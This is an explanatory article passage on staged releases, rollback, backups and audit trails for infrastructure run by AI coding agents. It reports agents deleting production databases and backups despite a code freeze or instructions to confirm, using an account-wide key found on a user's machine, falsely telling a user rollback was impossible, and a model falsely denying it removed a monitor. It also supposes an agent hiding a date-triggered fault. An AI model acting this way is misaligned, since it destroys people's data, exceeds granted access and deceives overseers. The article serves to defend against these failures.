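According to a copy of Google's report posted by the booking-software company Ventrata, engineers had prepared an emergency "red-button" switch for this part of the program. They had not put the new check behind a feature flag, which would have let them enable it one region at a time. BTW Media reports that most servers already running kept working, but the outage widely impaired the interfaces customers needed to inspect, change or recover their services. A customer in the middle of a staged release could have lost the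 ability to stop it.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 also involved a gradual change. Engineers were updating permissions on a group of database machines, a few at a time (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query on one of these machines produced a file that helps Cloudflare's network recognise automated visitors. On an updated machine, the query returned duplicate rows and the file doubled in size. The network's software accepted at most 200 entries, well above the usual 60 or so, and it crashed when the oversized file arrived.

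Cloudflare released the permission change in stages, but it sent the file that depended on that change to every machine on the network within minutes, because attackers change their methods quickly and the company wants its defences to keep up.

Staging even made the cause harder to find. While only some database machines had the update, the query produced a good file on one run and a bad one on the next, so the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Staff at first suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time.

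Both cases suggest that teams should stage data and configuration as well as programs. Staging takes time, and three hours is too long to delay each update to a defence against attackers. But teams can still run a simple test before a fast update, and a program can keep using its last good file when it can't read a new one. Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from customers, and to add "more global kill switches for features".

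Infrastructure files carry the same risk when many projects import the latest version of a shared module. If each project names an exact version instead, the team can update one project first.

### Faults that lie dormant

Microsoft's outage of November 2026 followed a slower rollout. In July, the company updated the gateway servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365, its office software. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), the update spread worldwide over several weeks with no sign of trouble. It then ran for more than three months without affecting customers.

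The update contained a fault that, under heavy load, made processes on a server wait for each other until the server stopped responding. Tests missed it because they used older machines with fewer processor cores, and the fault is worse on newer ones. The company tests mainly on weak machines because it expects those to fail first, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026).

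Microsoft (2026) names three conditions in its final report that together exposed the fault. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the gateways that also serve email, and North American use was at its peak. The preliminary report had attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14%, to an unrelated issue. The company says its gateways should normally cope with all three conditions at once.

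When servers failed, the system redirected their traffic to healthy ones, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive. Customers had trouble from 16:20 UTC on 12 November until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

A longer waiting period would probably not have helped, since three months of use by all customers had revealed nothing. Harsher tests might have helped, such as sending a canary on the newest hardware far more traffic than usual, or taking some of its neighbours out of service, to see whether it handles the load.

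Scattered servers began to fail about 15 hours before the company realised it had a serious problem. Engineers had to tell a new fault from ordinary trouble, as with the canary's one extra error an hour, and they were no longer watching for harm from an update they had finished months earlier.

The age of the change also made the response harder. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the company could not quickly revert the July change with its usual rollback, its feature flags or "flighting", its word for releasing to small groups first (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour.

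Microsoft keeps gaps between the groups of servers in different regions, which should have contained the failure but did not because of what the company called a separate issue. Releasing a change to one group first protects the others only if any failure stays within that group. On 13 November, as Roda recounts, a router being replaced at one remote site flooded other routers in the US air traffic control network, and all departures stopped for more than four hours. The backup system could not help because it ran on the same network.

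The fault behind AWS's October 2025 outage had also been dormant, but AWS names no new release as the trigger. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a race, a fault that depends on which of two processes finishes first. Other programs find DynamoDB, a database service, through DNS, the internet's address book, and AWS updates DynamoDB's entries there automatically. One program, the planner, repeatedly writes new plans listing the machines to use, and three copies of another program, the enactor, carry them out.

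Before it starts, each enactor checks that its plan is newer than the one in force. On 19 October, one enactor passed this check but was unusually slow, and while it worked through its list, a second enactor applied a much newer plan. The slow enactor then overwrote part of the newer plan with its old one. The second enactor, clearing away outdated plans, deleted the old plan that had just come into use. This left DynamoDB's main entry in Northern Virginia with no addresses, and the automation could not repair it.

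The enactors ran in three separate locations so that one could fail without stopping the others, but all three edited the same entry. Terraform prevents a similar mistake by refusing to apply outdated saved plans, but AWS's check ran too early to catch this one. Two agents could conflict in the same way if each confirms its information only at the start of a long task.

Dividing the system by region limited the harm. Customers with copies of their tables elsewhere could still use those copies, although some services in other regions failed because they depended on Northern Virginia. Afterwards, AWS switched off the planner and the enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity a single load balancer can remove at once when health checks fail.

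### Harms that the comparison misses

Some faults do damage immediately but don't register as failures. The clearest example is a change that widens access, such as replacing one storage bucket's name with a wildcard. The canary may even show fewer errors than the unchanged server, because requests that were once refused now succeed. An intruder might find the opening a year later. Reviewers and policy rules have to catch these changes, because a staged release can make them look like improvements.

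Slow damage to data is another. Hall describes an agent that makes a program retry failed payments but leaves out the key that lets the payment company recognise a repeat. If the company took the money but its reply got lost, the retry charges the customer again. Both the server and the payment company record a success, so the first sign of trouble may be a complaint days later. The stages don't contain this damage well either. The canary writes to the same orders database as the other 99 servers, so its wrong records can reach any customer, and they stay in the database after the software halts the release.

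The comparison also covers only what someone chose to measure. Without affecting errors or speed, a new image might double the electricity bill or copy customers' addresses into a log that too many employees can read. A change that breaks error reporting looks like an improvement because the canary appears to have no errors, so the halt rule should treat missing measurements as a failure.

Hall suggests that every pull request should explain how the team will know after release if the change is wrong. For the payment change, the measure could be the number of customers charged twice for the same order. Agents can draft such measures, and a reviewer can judge one in a minute. But the agent that wrote the change will tend to propose measures for the failures it has thought of.

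Staging is also weak against an agent that deliberately hides a fault, though it can catch mistakes by a careless one. An agent could write a change that behaves well until a certain date, or until the new image is on more than half of the servers, and the canary would pass every comparison.

### Staging at the pace of agents

Agents can also produce changes faster than the canary can test them, which puts pressure on the team to shorten the waiting period. Suppose the 120 daily changes from the earlier example all affect the shop's servers and each needs three hours on the canary. If the team tests them one at a time, only eight can go through each day. To fit in all 120, the team would have to cut the wait to 12 minutes, and the chance of seeing the one-in-10,000 fault at least once would drop from 95% to 18%.

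The team could instead keep the three hours and test 15 changes together. If errors then rise, any of the 15 may be responsible. Engineers can remove half of the changes, test again, and keep halving the group that contains the fault. This finds a single faulty change in at most four rounds, but four rounds take 12 hours, during which agents write another 60 changes. If the fault occurs only when two changes are combined, it may disappear when the team separates them, and 15 changes form 105 possible pairs.

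Giving each change its own server lets the team tell which change caused a fault. But it also exposes 15% of customers to unproven changes, and clashes between changes won't appear until later stages. In practice the problem is milder than these figures suggest, because many of the 120 changes would affect different services or only add labels, and the team can release those at the same time. The problem is most severe for shared parts such as networks and login systems, where a fault also does the most harm. A cap on the number of changes helps there.

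False alarms multiply as well. A halt rule that wrongly stops 5% of harmless releases would stop about six of the 120 each day. Engineers who restart six sound releases a day will soon do so without investigating, and their decision to resume will be no more of a check than approving a change without reading it.

Some evidence suggests that faster work is making systems less stable. Woodruff cites Google's DORA research for 2025, which linked AI adoption to more frequent but less stable releases. He also cites an analysis of about 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. On teams that used AI heavily, production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7%. Neither result shows that shorter waiting periods caused the problems. Agents' pull requests are longer than people's, so each would probably cause more incidents even if the team staged its release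 as carefully as before.

Agents could do some of the work of staging, such as watching a canary all night and sorting its errors by type, but they should not be able to override a halt. An agent instructed to finish a release may decide that a halt is a false alarm, and it may be right most of the time. The halt rule and its allowed difference therefore belong with the protected safeguards, and only a person should be able to resume a release that the rule has stopped.

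## Undoing a change

Rollback means returning a system to an earlier state after a change. The halt rule performs a simple rollback when it puts the old disk image back on a canary. The fourth premise of the case for review, that harm is limited and reversible, requires rollback to work for other changes too. A team may have to undo a change's effects on the text of its files, on the infrastructure that Terraform builds from them, or on things outside both, including customers' data and actions people took because of the change.

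The configuration text is easy to restore because Git's revert command adds a new commit that cancels an earlier one. If a team reverts a commit that opened port 8080 on a firewall, the pipeline closes the port within minutes. But anyone who copied a customer list through the open port still has it.

Reverting the change makes things worse for the orders database. Suppose a tired reviewer approved the encryption edit, and the pipeline replaced the database with an empty one. The revert changes the encryption setting back, so Terraform plans another replacement. That creates a second empty database and destroys any orders placed since the first replacement. The files and infrastructure now match last week's configuration, but the old orders are still missing because the files never contained them.

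Outdated files may not even restore the structure of a database. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a developer who gave Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal website. The agent set Prisma, a database tool, to use the live database as a scratch copy. Prisma empties scratch copies and rebuilds their tables from stored files, which in this case were out of date. All 22 tables lost their contents, and two disappeared because the files had never described them. The developer could recover most of the content from backups and other sources.

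### How far a change can be undone

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, and whoever carries out the rollback must be able to write it back without another person's help. The third condition is that no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Closing port 8080 meets the first two conditions, but it meets the third only if no outsider used the port while it was open.

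Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, from those with no effect to those that nobody can reverse. For infrastructure changes, four groups cover most cases:

| What the change affected | How a team undoes it | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings, and servers that hold no data | Revert the commit and apply the plan | Business lost while the fault was live |
| Stateful resources with a backup | Restore the backup as a new resource and switch to it | Anything written since the backup |
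| The structure of data that later writes depend on | Convert the newer records back, or write a further fix | Details that the new structure did not keep |
| Leaked secrets, sent messages and other outside effects | Replace the key, send a correction or refund the payment | Whatever other people now know or have done |

It is easy to underestimate how hard it can be to undo a change to data structure. Suppose an agent merges the shop's "street" and "city" columns into one "address" column, and the shop takes orders for a day before someone finds a fault. The older version of the shop's program needs two columns, but the new orders have only one, so someone has to work out where each street ends. The team can avoid this by keeping the old columns and having the program write to both the old and new ones until the team trusts the new version.

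A pull request could state which group a change belongs to, but reviewers should check the label. Waghmare and Sufi published AI-assisted draft ratings for 536 tools that agents can use, and labelled 115 of the tools irreversible. One of the two researchers later reviewed 148 of the tools, also with AI suggestions. Only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and another 67 put the tool in a class that is harder to undo.

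### What a backup brings back

Suppose the orders database holds 2 terabytes, the shop backs it up every day at midnight, and an agent deletes it at six in the evening. The team can copy data back at 200 megabytes a second:

> data lost = time since the last backup = 18 hours
>
> copying time = 2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 200 megabytes a second = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2 hours 47 minutes

If customers place fifty orders an hour, the shop loses 900 orders. The shop also stays closed for longer than the copying takes. If the team needs half an hour to notice the deletion, 15 minutes to stop the agents, half an hour to choose a backup and an hour to check the result, the outage lasts about five hours, including the copying.

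Hourly backups would limit the loss to an hour of data, but copying the data back would take just as long. A database can also save a continuous log of its writes. *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide from the cloud hosting company Railway, explains that such a log lets a team create a new database with the data as it stood at a chosen moment, such as just before the deletion. A standby copy that follows the live database shortens the outage, because the team can switch to it without copying 2 terabytes. But if an agent deletes rows inside the database, the standby deletes them too.

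None of this helps if the team discovers the damage too late. If a faulty program has been writing wrong prices for ten days and the shop keeps backups for seven, every backup contains wrong prices.

### Production data that agents deleted

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, a community for software companies. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and over 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeated it in capital letters, but the agent could still write to the database. After the deletion, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. Recovery worked because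 a usable earlier version existed and Lemkin did not rely on the agent's claim.

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the production system of his online course platform, including two and a half years of students' homework. Writing as alexeyondata, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he explains that he had changed computers and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Terraform therefore planned to build everything again, and had created some duplicates before he stopped it. He asked Claude Code to delete the duplicates and copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, put the old file in place and ran `terraform destroy`, which removes everything the state file lists. Grigorev let it run because he thought it would remove only the duplicates. He knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's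 my database?*

The command deleted the network, the servers, the database and all the automatic backups that Grigorev could see. He rebuilt parts of the system from the Terraform files relatively quickly. To recover the data, he upgraded his support contract, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that did not appear in his console. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The last nightly backup was about 21 hours old when the agent ran the command, so that backup would have lacked most of the day's submissions. Grigorev reports a full restoration and doesn't mention any missing data.

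PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar escape that April. Its founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database and its backups with one call to Railway, the company's host. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026), and PocketOS started to rebuild its records by hand. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the agent had found a key on the user's machine that gave access to the whole account. Railway also keeps separate backups at another site in case a data centre fails, and it has since recovered the database.

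Neither Grigorev nor Crane could have counted on those copies. Earlier that April, another customer asked Railway about a volume deleted through the same API, and an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that such deletions were immediate and permanent. Cases that end well may also get more publicity, so these three are weak evidence of how often recovery succeeds.

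It is also unclear how often agents delete data. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that GPT-5.6 deleted users' files when it had full access, but calls this extremely rare. Instructions to be especially persistent made the problem worse.

### Preparing for a bad deletion

A deletion lock makes the cloud provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the lock off. Grigorev now uses one in Terraform and another in his Amazon account. He points out that anyone with the right permissions can still remove both by command, so those permissions should belong to the people who own the safeguards. Toolmakers can also remove dangerous commands. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced that Prisma's new version has no reset command and no scratch database.

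Delayed deletion hides a resource and destroys it later. When PocketOS lost its data, Railway's web dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to the API and now delays the deletion of backups too. To recover a volume, an administrator has to use an emailed link, according to Railway's support bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. If an agent deletes a volume on Friday evening and nobody reads the email until Monday, the data is gone. A longer delay would help, but the company would pay for the storage for longer and take longer to erase data that a customer had asked it to delete.

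Backups need their own credentials. An agent that can delete a database and all its backups can do so in one mistaken step, as Grigorev and Crane found. A safer arrangement keeps backups in a separate account where the pipeline can add new ones but cannot delete or overwrite old ones. Very important data may justify a second provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a $124 billion fund that would have lost all its data on Google's cloud without a backup held by another company. Google's copies in other regions did not protect the data.

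Teams also need to practice restoring their backups. In October 2026, the finished season of a Swedish television show disappeared weeks before its release, and the edit could not be recovered because the backup system had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* cites newspaper sources who blamed an AI agent, while the broadcaster blamed "the human factor". In either case, a test restore could have revealed the backup failure while the edit still existed.

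Grigorev's system now runs such a test every night. An hour after the nightly backup, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the rows in one table. It then stops the new database and deletes the previous day's copy. The row count shows that the backup opens, but not that every table is complete. The shop's team could also compare the latest order numbers and total sales with the live database. Because the test program deletes a database every day, its key should work only on test copies.

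### Stopping the agent before the rollback

An agent that is still running may undo the rollback. If its task is to encrypt the orders database and it finds the database unencrypted, it will probably try again. GitOps software will also undo a repair made by hand while the faulty change is still in the repository.

TMTPost (2026) recounts how Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had told an agent to confirm before acting. It deleted more than 200 of her emails anyway, and she had to rush to her computer to shut it down. A production team needs something quicker, such as one command that anyone on call can run from a phone. A sensible order would be:

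1. Pause all agents that could touch the system, including subagents, and stop the pipeline from starting new runs.
2. Withdraw the agents' keys. Some short-lived keys keep working until they expire, so the team may have to block them separately.
3. Check for an apply that is already under way. Killing it halfway can leave resources half-built, so letting it finish may be safer unless it is deleting data.
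4. Pause any GitOps software, remove the faulty change from the files and read the new plan.
5. Restore the data as a new database, check it, and record it in the state file before anyone restarts the pipeline.

The last step uses a new database so that the damaged one stays untouched. This matters because an engineer clearing space for a restore late at night can easily delete the last good copy.

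Restoring an agent to an earlier point is separate from undoing its changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, which software can always cut back, from changes to the outside world, which it can reverse only in part. Replit's documentation likewise treats restoring the database and rolling back the app as separate choices. An agent whose memory has been wiped may repeat its mistake, so *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes that the agent return to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. In that design, the agent can request a rollback and give a reason, but the request itself cannot alter the environment. A team can get some of the same benefit by recording the reason for a reversal in the repository, where the next agent will read it.

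### When later changes depend on the faulty one

Rollback gets harder as people and agents build on a change. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small files. An agent edited a file, and a second writer then changed another paragraph. Restoring the agent's saved copy erased the second writer's work every time. A method that compared all three versions removed only the agent's edit. When both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but destroyed the row.

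The pace of agents makes such conflicts more likely. Suppose each later change has a 1% chance of depending on the faulty one. If *n* changes follow before anyone notices the fault, then:

> chance that nothing depends on the faulty change = 0.99ⁿ

At the forty changes a day that people made in the earlier example, the chance of a clean rollback is 67% after one day and 30% after three. At the agents' 120 a day, it is 30% after one day and under 3% after three. The 1% is a guess, and most label changes depend on nothing. But a team that once had a few days to notice a fault now has about a third of that time before a clean rollback becomes equally unlikely.

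The alternative is to write a new change that fixes the fault and keeps the later work, as Microsoft had to do with its months-old gateway update. Agents can draft such repairs quickly, and they can search hundreds of later changes for dependencies faster than a person can. Some systems already let agents handle the whole process of undoing a change. *POLAR* (2026) describes one, STRATUS, in which an "Undo Agent" keeps a list of executed actions and reverses them when a repair goes wrong. But a repair written during an outage could itself be faulty, and reviewers will be under pressure to approve it.

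If only agents can work out how to reverse a change, people can ask for a reversal but can no longer make one on their own authority. They have to believe the agent about what is possible and what the consequences will be, and the Replit agent was wrong about this. Abdelwahab also observes that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes the damage worse. Railway had a reason to emphasize agents' faults, because it had to explain its own faulty interface, but an agent that keeps trying is dangerous when only one good copy is left.

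*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory, found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works. Even fewer works had ways to reverse effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions.

### What people must still be able to do by hand

A team of ten can't redo 120 changes a day by hand, and it doesn't have to. It has to be able to stop the agents, return the system to a safe condition and keep it running while people work out what to do next. For the web shop, at least two people should be able to do each of these without an agent:

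- shut out every agent and pause the pipeline
- find the last good version of the files, read a plan and apply it from their own computer
- find the backups, open them with keys that no agent holds, and restore the orders database
- point the shop at the restored database and check its orders against the payment company's records
- replace a leaked key and tell the affected customers

They also need to know how long the system can run without new changes. If agents renew the shop's security certificates and install its updates, a few days' pause may be harmless, but a two-month pause could take the shop offline or leave it open to attack. Someone has to know which of those jobs comes due first and how to do it.

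These skills fade if agents normally do the work, and written instructions go out of date as the system changes. Twice a year, a team could hold a drill with every agent switched off, in which an engineer who has never restored the database does so from the instructions. The copying should take about 2 hours 47 minutes. If the whole drill takes two days, the team has learned how long a real outage might last and can correct the instructions before one happens.

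## Keeping a record of who changed what and why

A team has to find a change before it can undo it, and may be looking months after the change was applied. The case for review therefore relies on an audit trail, a lasting record of who proposed, approved and applied each change, and why. Git provides part of this record by keeping every edit to the repository. But it does not store what someone asked the agent to do, which plan the reviewer saw, or what happened in the cloud account after the change was applied.

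### One change, traced backwards

Suppose a stranger breaks into the program that sends the web shop's newsletter and copies 40,000 customer invoices. The program was supposed to read only product pictures. An investigator starts with the cloud provider's log of calls to the account and finds that ten weeks earlier the pipeline gave the newsletter program a wildcard permission covering every storage bucket.

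The pipeline puts its run number, 4127, in the name of its login session, so the number appears next to the call. The record for run 4127 identifies the saved plan and the commit. The commit leads to the pull request, which lists the reviewer and the agent's session. The session log contains the original request, in which a marketing manager asked the agent to stop the newsletter from failing with a permission error. The agent tried a wildcard, which stopped the error.

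The investigator now knows that nobody wanted the newsletter program to read invoices, so the team can narrow the permission at once. It can also search for other permission errors that the same agent solved in the same way. A missing record would have left a gap:

| Record | What it should hold | What the investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for what, and when | Whether anyone wanted the access |
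| Agent | Its account, exact model version and any subagents | Which other changes may have the same fault |
| Instructions | Standing instructions and the documents the agent read | Whether the agent made a mistake or followed text that an attacker had planted |
| Edit | The commit | What to revert |
| Plan | The saved plan, with provider and module versions | What the reviewer could have seen |
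| Checks | Each result, and the version of the rules | Whether the rules missed the wildcard or someone waived a warning |
| Approval | The approver, and the commit and plan they approved | Whether the approval came before the last edit |
| Apply | The run, its credentials and any errors | Whether the pipeline carried out the approved plan |
| Provider's log | Every call, with its account and time | Whether someone bypassed the pipeline, and what the intruder took |

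The references between the records matter too. Without the run number, the investigator would have to match the records by time, which is unreliable when runs overlap. If 120 changes reach production over an eight-hour day, a new run starts every four minutes on average, and several may overlap.

The provider's log can also have gaps. Amazon's log, CloudTrail, leaves out reads of individual files in a bucket unless the customer turns on logging for them. Without it, the shop might know that the newsletter program could read the invoices, but not whether anyone had used it to do so. By default, Amazon keeps only 90 days of history, so a team that wants older entries has to store its own copy.

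OpenAI points out that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a program starting or a file changing. The security team has to guess what the agent or its user was trying to do. OpenAI's Codex can therefore export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and the network connections it allowed or blocked. Because prompts can contain customers' details or passwords, the team should remove secrets before storing the logs and limit who can read them.

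### Making the record hard to alter

The name on a Git commit is weak evidence of who made it, because Git accepts whatever name and email address the author types. A signed commit is stronger evidence, because the author's computer uses a private key to compute a signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. If someone changes a single character of the commit, the check fails.

Git also links each commit to the one before it. It does this with a hash, a short code computed from some data, which comes out differently if the data change:

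> commit ID = hash(files, message, author, ID of the previous commit)

Altering an old commit changes its ID and the ID of every commit after it. Anyone with an earlier copy can detect the alteration by comparing that copy with the current history. Someone with enough permission can still replace the shared history, so the hosting service should block that for the main branch.

A valid signature on a commit or an approval proves that someone or something with access to the key signed exactly that content. It does not prove that the key's owner was at the keyboard or read the change. If an engineer leaves their key unlocked while an agent works on their laptop, the agent's commits can carry the engineer's signature. Some hardware keys work only when a person touches them, which shows that somebody was present, but that person can touch the key without reading the plan.

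A signature on the commit also doesn't show what the pipeline did with the files. Two open-source projects, in-toto and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), address this for software packages. With in-toto, a project's owners list the required steps and who may carry out each one. Every step produces a signed statement of what went in and what came out, and a program checks that the output of one step matches the input of the next.

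SLSA specifies what a statement about a build should contain and grades how far others can trust it. The first build level requires that a statement exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it. At the third, build steps that an author can edit cannot access the signing key. An organisation whose agents edit pipeline instructions needs the third level, because a build step with access to the key could sign a false statement.

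A team can treat a saved plan in the same way as a software package. Much simplified, the pipeline's signed statement about run 4127 might look like this:

```
plan:      hash 7c1e...
commit:    a94f...
state:     version 212
checks:    passed with 1 warning, rules version 58
approved:  m.okafor, for plan 7c1e...
agent:     shop-agent, session 3391, acting for d.reyes
```

Before applying the plan, the pipeline verifies the signature and recomputes the plan's hash, and it stops if either check fails. These checks give the investigator a reliable link between the approval and the apply, and they prevent the pipeline from applying a plan that nobody approved.

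Logs need protection of their own. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several measures, including writing logs to media that accept each entry only once, storing them on a separate system, and requiring two people to authorise a deletion. NIST also recommends that only some administrators manage logging, since an administrator under audit could switch it off or edit the entries. An agent with an administrator's rights could do the same.

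In the cloud, a team can keep its logs in a separate account and lock the storage so that nobody can overwrite or delete an entry before a set date. Each entry in an append-only log can also include the hash of the one before, as in Git. The team must then keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere, because someone who controls the whole log could rewrite entries and recompute the hashes.

Measures that protect a log cover only the entries that reach it. An agent that writes its own record can leave things out, so the software that runs the agent's commands should write the record and immediately send each entry to another system.

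### Agents that work under people's names

In Barrak and colleagues' GitHub data, silent agents outnumbered disclosed ones by 2.6 to 1 overall from January 2025 to May 2026. From June 2025, disclosed agents opened about 700 to 1,300 infrastructure pull requests a month, while the number from silent agents kept rising. In May 2026 alone, the ratio was at least five to one.

Some tools automatically add a line to the commit that credits the agent as co-author, and anyone who opens the commit can read it. Developers can switch this off, and the record then doesn't show the agent's part in the work. A missing credit doesn't necessarily mean the developer is hiding the agent's involvement.

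Developers may have a reason not to disclose an agent's work. Maintainers merged 86.6% of pull requests when a developer submitted Copilot's commits, and 70.3% when Copilot opened the request itself. The rates for Devin were 65.9% and 42.8%, though the first is based on only 88 requests. Claude's two rates were nearly the same. Developers may have checked the work more carefully before submitting it themselves, so the figures don't prove that maintainers are prejudiced against agents.

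If the newsletter change had gone in under an engineer's name, the team couldn't tell from the record whether the engineer chose the wildcard or told an agent to fix the error and never looked at the result. The team might then blame an engineer for an agent's mistake, or an engineer might blame an agent for their own. The team also couldn't list everything the agent had done, or withdraw its access without locking out the engineer.

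In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose that access systems distinguish agents from people and link each agent to a particular user. The existing standards they consider include OAuth, which programs use to get limited access on someone's behalf. An OAuth extension lets a single access token name both the person and the program acting for them, so a log can record both.

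The catalogue already has a control that calls for "irrefutable evidence" of who did something, including when a process acted on a person's behalf. How to provide such evidence for agents is still undecided, as is whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task. Booth and colleagues ask the public both questions. According to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session description, their paper drew over 600 formal responses, and NIST plans a project to demonstrate solutions.

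Separate identities bring extra work, since someone has to issue, review and withdraw the accounts. They can also make it easy to blame an agent for work that a person assigned, so every entry should name that person as well as the agent. It should also name the model version, because a supplier's update can change how an agent behaves while its account name stays the same.

### When the stated reason is not the real one

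A complete record of an agent's explanations may still give the wrong reason for a change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's choice, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Newer models may do better, but in October 2026 GPT-6 Astra falsely denied having removed a monitor.

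Investigators should therefore check an agent's explanation against the prompts, commands and results that other software recorded. If the newsletter agent had described its pull request as "Simplify storage permissions", the permission error in the session log just before the edit would have been better evidence of why the agent made the change.

### What official rules require

US federal agencies have to apply the controls in NIST's catalogue, and many other organisations adopt them voluntarily. The U.S. Department of Education's *Information Technology (IT) Configuration Management (CM) Standard* (2025), for example, builds on them. Several concern change review and its records:

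| Control | What it requires |
|---|---|
| CM-3, change control | Decide which kinds of change to control; review each proposal and approve or refuse it; document the decision; keep the records |
| CM-5, access for change | Define and enforce who may make changes |
| AU-2 and AU-3, logging | Choose which events to log, and justify the choice; record what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who was involved |
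| AU-6, log review | Examine the logs at set intervals and report suspicious activity |
| AU-9, log protection | Prevent unauthorised access, alteration and deletion, and alert someone if they occur |
| AU-10, non-repudiation | Keep evidence that a person, or a process acting for them, took a given action |

The organisation decides many of the details, such as how long to keep records. NIST's baselines require CM-3 only for systems where a failure would do at least moderate harm, and AU-10 only where it would do severe harm.

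The controls apply no matter who writes a change, so they already cover an AI agent that manages a federal agency's servers. CM-3 doesn't explicitly require a human approver. But NIST describes the required impact analysis as work for skilled personnel, and its optional two-person rule calls for "two qualified individuals". An agency that let a model approve changes alone would have trouble reconciling that with the text.

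NIST is also writing versions of the catalogue for AI. Its October 2026 project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists planned versions for single agents and for groups of agents but includes no draft of either.

The European Union's AI Act has stricter rules for a narrower group of systems. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Only systems for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, must also log who verified a result. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

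Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I.

Ordinary infrastructure agents will mostly fall outside them even then. Annex III lists critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it covers only "safety components" in these areas. The amended law defines safety components as parts that protect people's health and safety or property, or whose failure endangers them. According to its preamble, a system meant solely for automation, efficiency or better performance does not serve a safety function.

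The European Commission's draft guidelines class software that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk, for example, but not software that manages trouble tickets or optimises a network. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing on the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, adds that the operator must also be an organisation that its government has designated as critical, and that systems used only for cybersecurity aren't high-risk.

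The web shop's agent is therefore not high-risk, and an agent that sets up office servers for a power company probably isn't either. An agent that can change a data centre's fire alarm settings is a harder case, because an error could endanger people. Other laws can require records whether or not AI is involved. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to record, test, approve and verify all changes to their computer systems.

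### Whether anyone reads the record

One objection to relying on audit trails is that they don't deter anyone if nobody reads them. An engineer who expects a colleague to trace one of their changes every month has a reason to be careful, but that reason fades if nobody ever does. The objection is stronger for AI agents, which produce far more entries and don't risk losing a job.

Even a record that nobody has read is useful once someone notices harm. The investigator used it to find the newsletter change and its cause, and a team planning a rollback needs the same information. But the wildcard permission had been there for ten weeks, and nobody found it in the record until after the theft. To find such problems earlier, someone has to read the logs before an incident occurs.

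People can't read everything. If each of the 120 daily changes produced 300 log entries, there would be 36,000 entries a day, or ten hours' reading at one a second. A program can compare records much faster. The most useful comparison starts with the provider's log and looks for an approved change behind every action:

```
for each call in provider_log that changes something:
    run = the pipeline run named in the call
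    if run does not exist:
        alert("Change made outside the pipeline")
    else if the call does not match run.plan:
        alert("Change missing from the plan")
    else if run.plan has no valid approval:
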